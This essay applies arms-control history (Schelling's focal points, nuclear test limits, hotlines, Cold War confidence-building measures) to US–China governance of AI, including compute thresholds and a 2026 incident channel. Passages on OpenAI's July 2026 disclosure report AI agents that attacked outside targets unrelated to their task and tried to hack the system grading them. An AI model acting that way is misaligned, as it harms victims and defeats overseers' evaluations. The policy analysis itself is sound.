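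Schelling granted that it is hard to explain why a small nuclear bomb should be treated differently from the same explosive power in TNT, but he thought this did not matter. If everyone believes that the first nuclear explosion makes a war far more dangerous, everyone has a reason to avoid it, and each year without one strengthens the belief. He observed that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in later wars, it had a strong case for using some in Korea without any military need, just to prevent a precedent against their use.

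Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar pattern over a longer list of weapons. Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War the European powers banned only gas released by projectiles, so Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres, which used canisters, was technically legal. In the summer of 1940 Germany and Britain were still bombing only military targets when German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. However, Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of no special value, so the pattern may arise because governments agree to complete bans on weapons they can do without.

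Treaties have limited nuclear tests both by kind and by size. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, and a test in the air leaves fallout that other countries can detect. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Nothing changes physically at 150 kilotons, and each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.75 when an explosion becomes ten times larger, so an error of 0.3 in the magnitude could make a lawful test of 100 kilotons look like a violation of about 250 kilotons.

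In the 1980s, American officials accused Moscow of probable violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. They had not fully allowed for the rock under the main Soviet test site, which carried seismic waves more strongly than the rock in Nevada. The two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, and the treaty came into force only in 1990. Yet the limit more or less held during those years, and neither side resumed the underground tests of several megatons that both had conducted before. The SALT and START agreements also used numbers and complicated rules. Lamberth and Scharre attribute their success to the fact that only two parties had to agree and that the rules applied to building weapons in peacetime. A number can therefore work as a limit, but it needs a written agreement and a way of measuring that both sides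 accept.

### Two experiments

Economists have since tested Schelling's idea more carefully. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to two groups. Members of one group could answer however they liked, while members of the other were told to try to give the same answer as an anonymous partner, chosen at random from the people in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces some of the results.

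| Question | Answer | Share when answering freely | Share when trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Any positive number | 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% |
| Any flower | Rose | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Any colour | Red | 33.0% | 58.9% |

People trying to match a stranger's answer did more than name their favourites. Among those who answered freely, blue was the most popular colour and 7 the most popular number, but those trying to match converged on red and 1. Hardly anyone named 1990, presumably the year of the experiment, unless they were trying to match.

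These partners had no reason to disagree. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) examined what happens when partners do. Students played once, for real money, with an anonymous classmate. Each chose X or Y, and they were paid only if they chose the same letter. In the simplest version, a match on either letter paid each player $5. In the others, a match on X paid one player slightly more, and a match on Y paid the other slightly more. In the $6 version, a match on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, and a match on Y paid the reverse, according to the instructions in the web appendix. Isoni and colleagues report the results.

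| Payoffs when the players match | Share choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make the players match less often than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them more. If six in ten do that on each side, a pair matches only 48 percent of the time. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players leaned towards the letter that favoured their partner, and so they also failed to match.

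Schelling had also tried unequal games, and thought that the player who got the worse deal from the focal point quite often accepted it. Later experiments support him in part. In one that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players each claimed one of two discs on a screen, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. The position of the discs helped the players coordinate, but only when the difference in value was small. When the discs had equal value and each player had one nearby, the players earned 84 percent of the money available. With discs worth 6 and 5, they earned 65 percent, compared with 49 percent when position gave no clue. With discs worth 10 and 1, they earned 37 percent with the clue and 35 percent without it.

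Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger sums made people better at coordinating on a salient label when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. This gives reason to doubt that governments will converge on a limit to AI simply because so much depends on it.

Coordination problems come mainly from disagreement about which option is better, and less from one side gaining more. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng showed this with a game in which a husband and wife must pick the same one of two pizza restaurants. The wife likes pizza more, so she gains more wherever they meet, but neither cares which restaurant it is. Players matched more often in this game, even when one earned 17 and the other 4, than in games where each preferred a different option.

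Washington and Beijing would mostly prefer different limits on AI. A cap at the size of today's largest models would preserve the American lead, while a higher cap would give Chinese companies room to catch up. Each government can find a natural-looking number that suits it. It would be better to start where both would rank the possible limits in the same order, even if one gains more from them. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country obviously wants a different version of that rule.

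The experiments involved strangers who played once for a few dollars, whereas governments can talk and watch each other for years. Pairs who decided together found the focal option more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging, since governments decide in groups. But letting players talk did not restore the influence of labels. When players could exchange offers for 90 seconds, they first tried to claim all the available money and then to share it as equally as they could. Labels mattered only when several deals were equally good by those standards. In a formal negotiation over AI, a government that thinks the terms unfair is therefore unlikely to accept them just because the proposed limit is a round number.

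### Compute thresholds

A limit that rivals keep without constant negotiation should be conspicuous and fixed, and both sides should be able to see when someone crosses it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that "no AI" fails immediately as a limit, because nobody agrees on what counts as AI, and banning all of it would be like banning industry in the nineteenth century.

The most precise candidate is a compute threshold, which ties a limit or duty to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York use 10²⁶ in their laws on frontier developers. All three laws impose duties, such as publishing safety plans, but none caps the size of a model. Schelling thought that rivals often adopt whatever convention is already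 available, as home buyers use a standard contract. These numbers could therefore become the starting point for a cap.

Both numbers are conspicuous in the way that $1,000,000 was to Schelling's respondents. But because there are two of them, like two houses on the map, a developer or government can point to whichever suits it. Neither number marks an abrupt change in a model, just as 150 kilotons doesn't mark one in a bomb.

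Outsiders also cannot easily see when a training run crosses the limit. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40 percent of this capacity. The run then performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations after 145 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days. The building looks the same in a satellite photograph whether the chips are training one large model, training ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions. Enforcing a cap would require some way to check what the chips are doing.

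Models trained with fewer operations than the threshold can also become more capable over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the number by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

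| Time in which the operations needed halve | Operations needed two years later | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |

Epoch AI's data run from 2012 to 2023, and if progress has sped up since then, the top row is the better guide. The estimate also leaves out two changes that weaken the threshold further. Many newer models give better answers by computing for longer after training, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Distillation also lets a developer copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one.

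Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up with this. But the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year or faster, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold, and companies will ask regulators to raise it. If the threshold has to fall to track the danger and rise to spare ordinary products, it will be up for negotiation every year and lose the main advantage of a focal point, which is that nobody has to bargain over it again. Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies must file reports, because a mistake there does little harm and a legislature can correct it.

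A limit could be defined by a model instead of a number. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. GPT-4 was a better focal point than any power of ten because everyone in the field knew it and it had no close rival. But "more powerful" had no agreed measure, OpenAI had not published how much computing it had used to train GPT-4, and within two years several companies had surpassed the model.

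### Red lines and the automation of AI research

AI safety writers use "red line" to mean something that no AI system may do, or that nobody may use AI to do, whatever the size of the model. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed several. They said AI systems should not assist in designing weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, a group that included scientists and former politicians asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

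Some of these lines mark a difference of kind. A machine either has the authority to launch a nuclear weapon or it doesn't. Others involve a difference of degree, because somebody has to decide which losses are serious and how much help with a weapon counts. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own AI agents that came very close to the line on cyberattacks. Whether they crossed it depends on how much harm they did. Nobody outside OpenAI could have watched the break-ins happen, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the company responsible.

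Red lines are more stable than compute thresholds, because a forbidden act remains the same act when training gets cheaper. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent. Lamberth and Scharre note that it forbids weapons specifically designed to blind, rather than limiting a laser's power, and that it has worked so far. But a laser designed to blind is of little use for anything else, whereas the skill that lets a model find a security flaw also lets it repair one. Red lines therefore work better when they forbid actions by people or systems than when they forbid model capabilities.

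The employees who signed the July statement were worried about another boundary, the automation of AI research. Companies will approach full automation gradually, as models take over coding, then running experiments, then choosing what to try next. A rival would therefore see no change on any particular day, even though full automation sounds like a difference of kind because it leaves no humans in the work.

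Most of the danger may also arise before research is fully automated. If AI did a share *f* of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. Real gains would be smaller, because automated work also takes time and experiments need scarce chips. Still, a company that stopped at 99 percent would comply with a ban on full automation while keeping most of the speed that made the ban seem necessary.

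A lower percentage would bring back the problem of the eleventh bomb, and companies would argue about how to measure it. A better version might require a named person to understand and approve every large training run before it starts. That is a yes-or-no rule, and it would not weaken as training became cheaper. The approval could still become a formality, with an employee signing a plan that one model wrote and another checked. Rivals would need evidence from inside the company to notice this, because it would not be visible from outside the data centre.

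## Hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

A hotline is a standing, tested channel for urgent messages between rival governments. A government that can't see into its rival's data centres may one day need one to ask quickly whether an attack by an AI system was deliberate. Ambassadors can carry such messages too, but they first have to reach the right official, perhaps at night, and convince him that they speak for their president. With a hotline, each government already knows who will receive a message and how to tell that it is genuine, and the people at both ends have practised.

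### The line between Washington and Moscow

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no hotline during the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev sent a long letter on 26 October 1962 that took about twelve hours to arrive in full. A second, harsher message followed before the Americans had answered. To save time, Moscow broadcast its next messages on public radio. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

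Schelling had recommended a direct line while advising the Kennedy administration, and after the Cuban Missile Crisis both the US and Soviet governments wanted one. They signed an agreement in Geneva in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August. It carried only text, although films show a red telephone. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the other side's staff translated the messages.

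Text is safer than speech in a crisis. A live interpreter can mistranslate a word, and a frightened leader can say something he hasn't thought through, whereas advisers can study a written message before anyone replies. Text was also easier to encrypt. The operators combined each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once, and the other end needed a matching tape to decode it. This made messages hard to forge, and neither government had to reveal its more secret codes to the other. The operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so that they could find faults before a crisis, such as when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable.

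The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote to President Johnson that morning. McNamara later recalled that the line ended in the Pentagon and that he had to have it connected to the White House. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages over six days.

On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft from the Sixth Fleet to the ship and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why, so that Moscow would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin threatened "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped its advance. One of Johnson's advisers checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson replied calmly and moved the fleet closer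 to Syria, and the fighting ended that day.

The hotline did not end the war, since Israel had by then taken most of what it wanted. The *Liberty* message is better evidence of the hotline's value, because Washington used it to explain, while the aircraft were in the air, a military movement that the Soviets could easily have misread. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare the explanation with what the aircraft did.

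### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. A telephone line between the two presidents had existed since 1998. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally, but for hours no one took his calls. The most likely explanation is that no Chinese official wanted to speak before the leadership had decided what to say.

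The two defence ministries set up their own hotline in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says that China typically prefers direct, private, bilateral messages when it is worried about escalation. On that view, Beijing refused the call in 2023 because it did not expect the balloon to lead to a war, so it could show anger at little risk. American officials also say China has compared hotlines to seat belts for speeding drivers. If Beijing wants American planes and ships to stay away from its coast, it may see some advantage in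 keeping their missions dangerous.

In 2013, the United States and Russia set up a channel for cyber incidents. They agreed to send notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled arms control messages since the 1980s, and added a telephone line between senior officials. On 31 October 2016, a week before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the channel to warn Moscow against interfering. Moscow confirmed receipt but answered only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

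The US–Russia cyber channel was fast and secure, and someone answered when Washington used it to warn Moscow about election interference in 2016, but the two sides had no misunderstanding to clear up. A hotline helps when at least one government is mistaken about the other and both want to correct the mistake. If one side is attacking on purpose, the other can still use the channel to send a threat, though the threat's strength depends on the force behind it. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count that year, but nobody outside Moscow can tell whether the warning played a part.

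Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that the United States and China can sustain a dialogue on shared risks when the meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. Its model is an agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. China called off those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. So even well-designed regular meetings may stop just when tension rises, and how much each side values answering the other matters more than the schedule or the equipment.

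### The channel agreed in 2026

A 2023 workshop had already proposed hotlines for AI, and an article in Lawfare described situations where one might help. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell Beijing that whatever the drone does next is unintended.

Official interest came later. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent doubted talks would happen if China were ahead in AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese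 security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

Xi Jinping came to Washington for a summit later that month. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American negotiators had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. The governments announced the result in separate statements on 25 and 26 September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

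| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement kept the ordinary one. Trump's term looks harmless as long as everyone knows what he means, but a later official could take it literally and argue that no incident so far had involved super intelligence.

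The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately set a limit, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan.

In October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. A spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue so far in a speech. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving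 their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Chinese state agency Xinhua's report on the speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the alerts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and Trump spoke against global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. This agreement goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent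 says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel among the meeting's results. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The leaders discussed AI in November, but by early December there was no public sign that the dialogue itself had met or that the channel was open. When the agreement came out, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that this was still unclear, as was who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert.

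A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how hard it will be to define an incident. An American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026), which draws on a CNN report. No AI system had escaped anyone's control, and a human was involved throughout. In Bessent's terms it was arguably a serious incident involving an American model, but to report it Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it had nearly seized a Chinese ship by mistake. It is also unclear whether Beijing would have to send an alert if a criminal in a third country carried out an attack by running an open-weight Chinese model on rented computers. Beijing might know less about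 the attack than the victim does.

### What could Washington have said about OpenAI's agents?

The break-ins that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July are a good test case because the company had not ordered them. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. The consequences could have been more serious if one of the targets had been a Chinese network that both a bank and the army relied on.

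Washington would probably have had nothing to report in the first hours, because it would not have known what had happened. The old Soviet and American centres reported their own governments' actions, such as missile launches. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the most advanced AI belongs to private companies, which the US government regulates lightly. Some of the year's incidents became public only because companies disclosed them, and some only months later. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. This seems right for a channel that promises prompt alerts.

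Once OpenAI had told Washington about the attacks, US officials could truthfully have said that software run by an American company was attacking outside computers, that no part of the US government had ordered this, and that the company was trying to stop it. They could also have listed the internet addresses the attacks came from. They could not yet have promised that the attacks were over or explained why the agents had behaved as they did. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Such an investigation can help to restore trust afterwards, but it takes too long to inform a leader who has only minutes to decide.

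Beijing would have had little reason to believe the denial alone, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent, and expect a denial from 90 percent of innocent governments and 80 percent of guilty ones. The denial would lower their estimate only to about 18 percent (0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9)).

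A detailed warning is more convincing because it helps the victim block the attack, which an attacker would rarely want. The table below assumes that only 10 percent of guilty governments would send one. The result then depends on how often innocent governments send one, which depends on how quickly their companies inform them.

| What Beijing receives | Chance of a deliberate attack if 90% of innocent governments warn in time | The same if only 30% do |
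|---|---|---|
| A detailed warning | 3% | 8% |
| Nothing | 69% | 24% |

The bottom row describes a danger created by the channel itself. Once both governments have promised prompt alerts, each will see the other's silence as a sign of guilt. If Beijing assumes that Washington always knows what American companies' systems are doing, it will put the chance of a deliberate attack at 69 percent, compared with 24 percent under a more realistic view of American oversight. A government that opens such a channel before it can get fast reports from its own companies could make a crisis worse. It would do better to say openly how much it can promise.

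The details that make a warning believable are often the ones officials least want to share. If the agents had used an unknown security flaw, describing it would have helped China protect its networks but also given Chinese hackers a new way into American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information. The addresses behind an attack are a fairly good example, since the victim can check them against its own records and they soon lose their value. The American and Soviet centres used short messages in a fixed format, and an AI channel could do the same. The first notice would contain only what the sender already knew and a time for the next message.

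Even a detailed warning could have been cover for a deliberate attack, since an attacker could stop after getting what it came for, hand over the addresses and blame a test that went wrong. This excuse is more believable now that such accidents happen, and Amodei writes that similar but milder ones have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. To judge the warning, Chinese investigators would have had to look at what the agents took. Agents trying to raise a test score should have gone after answers and the grading system. If they had copied military files instead, the warning would have been hard to believe.

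## Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notice, observation or an exchange of information, that lets rivals see that an activity is not a threat, without limiting their capability. Officials use a hotline only after something has alarmed them, but most other confidence-building measures work earlier. If two neighbours agree that neither may own more than 5,000 tanks, that is a limit, and counting the tanks is verification. If one neighbour tells the other six weeks ahead that 300 tanks will leave their barracks for an exercise, that is a confidence-building measure. For AI, a cap on training runs would be a limit, inspecting chips to enforce it would be verification, and telling a rival government how a new model behaved in safety tests would be a confidence-building measure.

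The categories overlap in practice. Some agreements let inspectors check that a notice was accurate, and some forbid very large exercises unless the host has announced them far in advance. A ban of this kind restricts how an army uses its tanks, but not how many it has.

### Why silence becomes informative

An army preparing for an exercise calls up reservists, moves tanks and stocks fuel near the border, much as it would before an invasion. Suppose 2 percent of such build-ups lead to an attack. A neighbour who sees one and knows nothing else has to put the risk of attack at 2 percent. Now suppose the two countries agree to give notice of exercises. If 98 percent of harmless exercises are announced, and 30 percent of attackers give false notice as cover, a build-up with notice leads to an attack only 0.6 percent of the time, and one without notice 42 percent of the time.

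If armies fail to announce a fifth of their harmless exercises, the lack of a notice raises the estimated chance that an exercise is hostile only to about 7 percent. Notices become useful after armies have routinely announced their exercises for years.

Critics pointed out early on that an attacker can defeat the notification rule by always giving notice. *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek 1998) describes how inspection answers this objection. An attacker who admits inspectors risks discovery and has to weaken his preparations to hide them. If he turns the inspectors away, his refusal serves as a warning.

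In February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain the Russian troops on Ukraine's border, using a European procedure from 1990 for questioning "unusual military activities". Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then called. Its refusal to cooperate was a warning of the invasion that began on 24 February, but American intelligence had already warned of an attack, and this further warning did not stop it.

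### Notice of exercises, from Helsinki to Stockholm

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contained the first confidence-building measures for Europe as a whole. Darilek writes that neutral states pushed for them because they resented their exclusion from the two alliances' talks on troop cuts. Neither superpower was keen on the measures. In 1986 the same 35 states agreed on much stricter ones in Stockholm.

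| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host wishes | Compulsory invitations from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal, up to three a year in each country |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | Forbidden above 40,000 troops unless announced a year ahead, and above 75,000 unless announced two years ahead |
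| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |

The peace research institute SIPRI calls the first ten years of these measures "generally disappointing". The Soviet bloc sent vague notices and seldom invited observers from NATO. In the spring of 1981, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised in Poland, where the trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. The Pact gave no notice because, it said, fewer than 25,000 troops were taking part. That autumn Moscow announced a much larger exercise but left out the number of troops, apparently about 100,000, and gave an exercise area roughly as large as Poland. Soviet leaders wanted the Poles to feel threatened, so they had no reason to reassure them with detailed notices.

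The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allowed a suspicious government to name an area in another country and send four inspectors, who could enter within 36 hours of the request. They could take photographs and fly over the area, but had to finish within 48 hours. Even a country as large as the Soviet Union had to accept only three inspections a year, or six days in total. The rules also had a loophole for alerts, which are exercises held without warning to the troops taking part. Governments had to give notice of an alert only when it began, and to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

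These rules probably account for little of the calm that followed. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, which would have been unthinkable five years earlier. But the talks succeeded only because Gorbachev's government agreed to on-site inspection in the late summer of 1986, and his other policies would have reduced the fear of attack anyway. Darilek, who thinks well of the measures, concludes that they had little to do with the revolutions that ended the Cold War in Europe, and that those revolutions contributed far more than the measures did to the troop cuts of 1990.

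*Success or Failure?* (Lachowski and Rotfeld 2002) makes its case for success on the grounds that confidence-building survived while the talks on troop cuts ran from 1973 to 1987 and produced nothing. This is good evidence that rivals can agree to give notice of military exercises when they can't agree to reduce their forces, but only weak evidence that giving notice prevented a war, since NATO and the Warsaw Pact had not attacked each other before the measures began in 1975 either.

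### Incidents at sea

The American and Soviet navies provide a better test. During the 1960s their ships bumped each other and their aircraft staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over the aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for American and Soviet captains and pilots when they met. They had to use standard signals and keep clear of the other side's formations and of ships launching aircraft. They could not simulate attacks or shine lights at a ship's bridge. Each side had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or planes. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not directly affect the size or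 weapons of either fleet.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, and the two navies had no serious incident. Incidents might have fallen without the agreement, because these were also the best years of détente and the United States was leaving Vietnam, where its ships had often met Soviet ones.

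The years after 1979 are more informative, because relations were getting worse. In the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how, after two more incidents, American officials considered postponing the yearly review of the Incidents at Sea agreement, due to be held in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans attended but declined the more lavish entertainment.

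The reviews continued through 1983. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said that year that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman gave no figures, and he spoke for one side. Still, the two navies corrected their behaviour while relations between their countries were poor, so better relations can't explain the change, and the agreement was probably part of the reason.

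Tension may even have helped. A reviewer for Air University reads Winkler's book as showing that navies cooperate partly because political hostility makes an accident more dangerous. The agreement also required little of either side. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) finds the same pattern in missile launch notifications, where modest bilateral agreements have lasted and broad, intrusive schemes have often failed.

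The rules in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement were surprisingly vague. Moscow wanted fixed distances, which would have been clearer limits, but the US Navy refused, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes the dispute as still unresolved 45 years later. The vagueness was tolerable because officers met yearly and could settle what "well clear" meant by reviewing actual cases. The meetings could not restrain a government that wanted to intimidate. Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past American warships in 2016 and 2017, although the two navies still met to review the agreement.

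Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because it would not have covered the fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrols responsible for most of the harassment. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships stopped in front of the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, and forced it to make an emergency halt. An agreement between governments about AI has the same weakness if it leaves out the companies that build the models.

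### Six measures for foundation models

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on applying these ideas to foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) describes six measures that the participants proposed.

| Measure | Progress by early December 2026 |
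|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents but have not said that it is open |
| Incident sharing | The European Union and California require reports to their own authorities, and New York will from January 2027 |
| System cards and similar reports | Leading developers usually publish them, and California requires a public report with each new frontier model |
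| Content provenance and watermarks | China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and EU law contains a similar duty |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and government institutes from several countries, not including China, have run joint tests |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its testing software, and Washington expects to exchange testing methods with Beijing |

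Most of this progress has been within countries or among friendly ones, whereas the Cold War measures were between adversaries. Incident sharing is the clearest example. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. The reports go to state officials and are largely confidential, so they don't inform the Chinese government. China's rules on cyber incidents likewise send reports to Chinese regulators. An international channel would depend on company reports, which these laws could still provide.

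The workshop's participants could not agree on what counts as an incident, and legislators have also found this hard. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 hurt nobody, so a company could argue that it need not report such an event. The Incidents at Sea reviews were more useful because they covered near misses, which officers could still discuss calmly because nobody had died.

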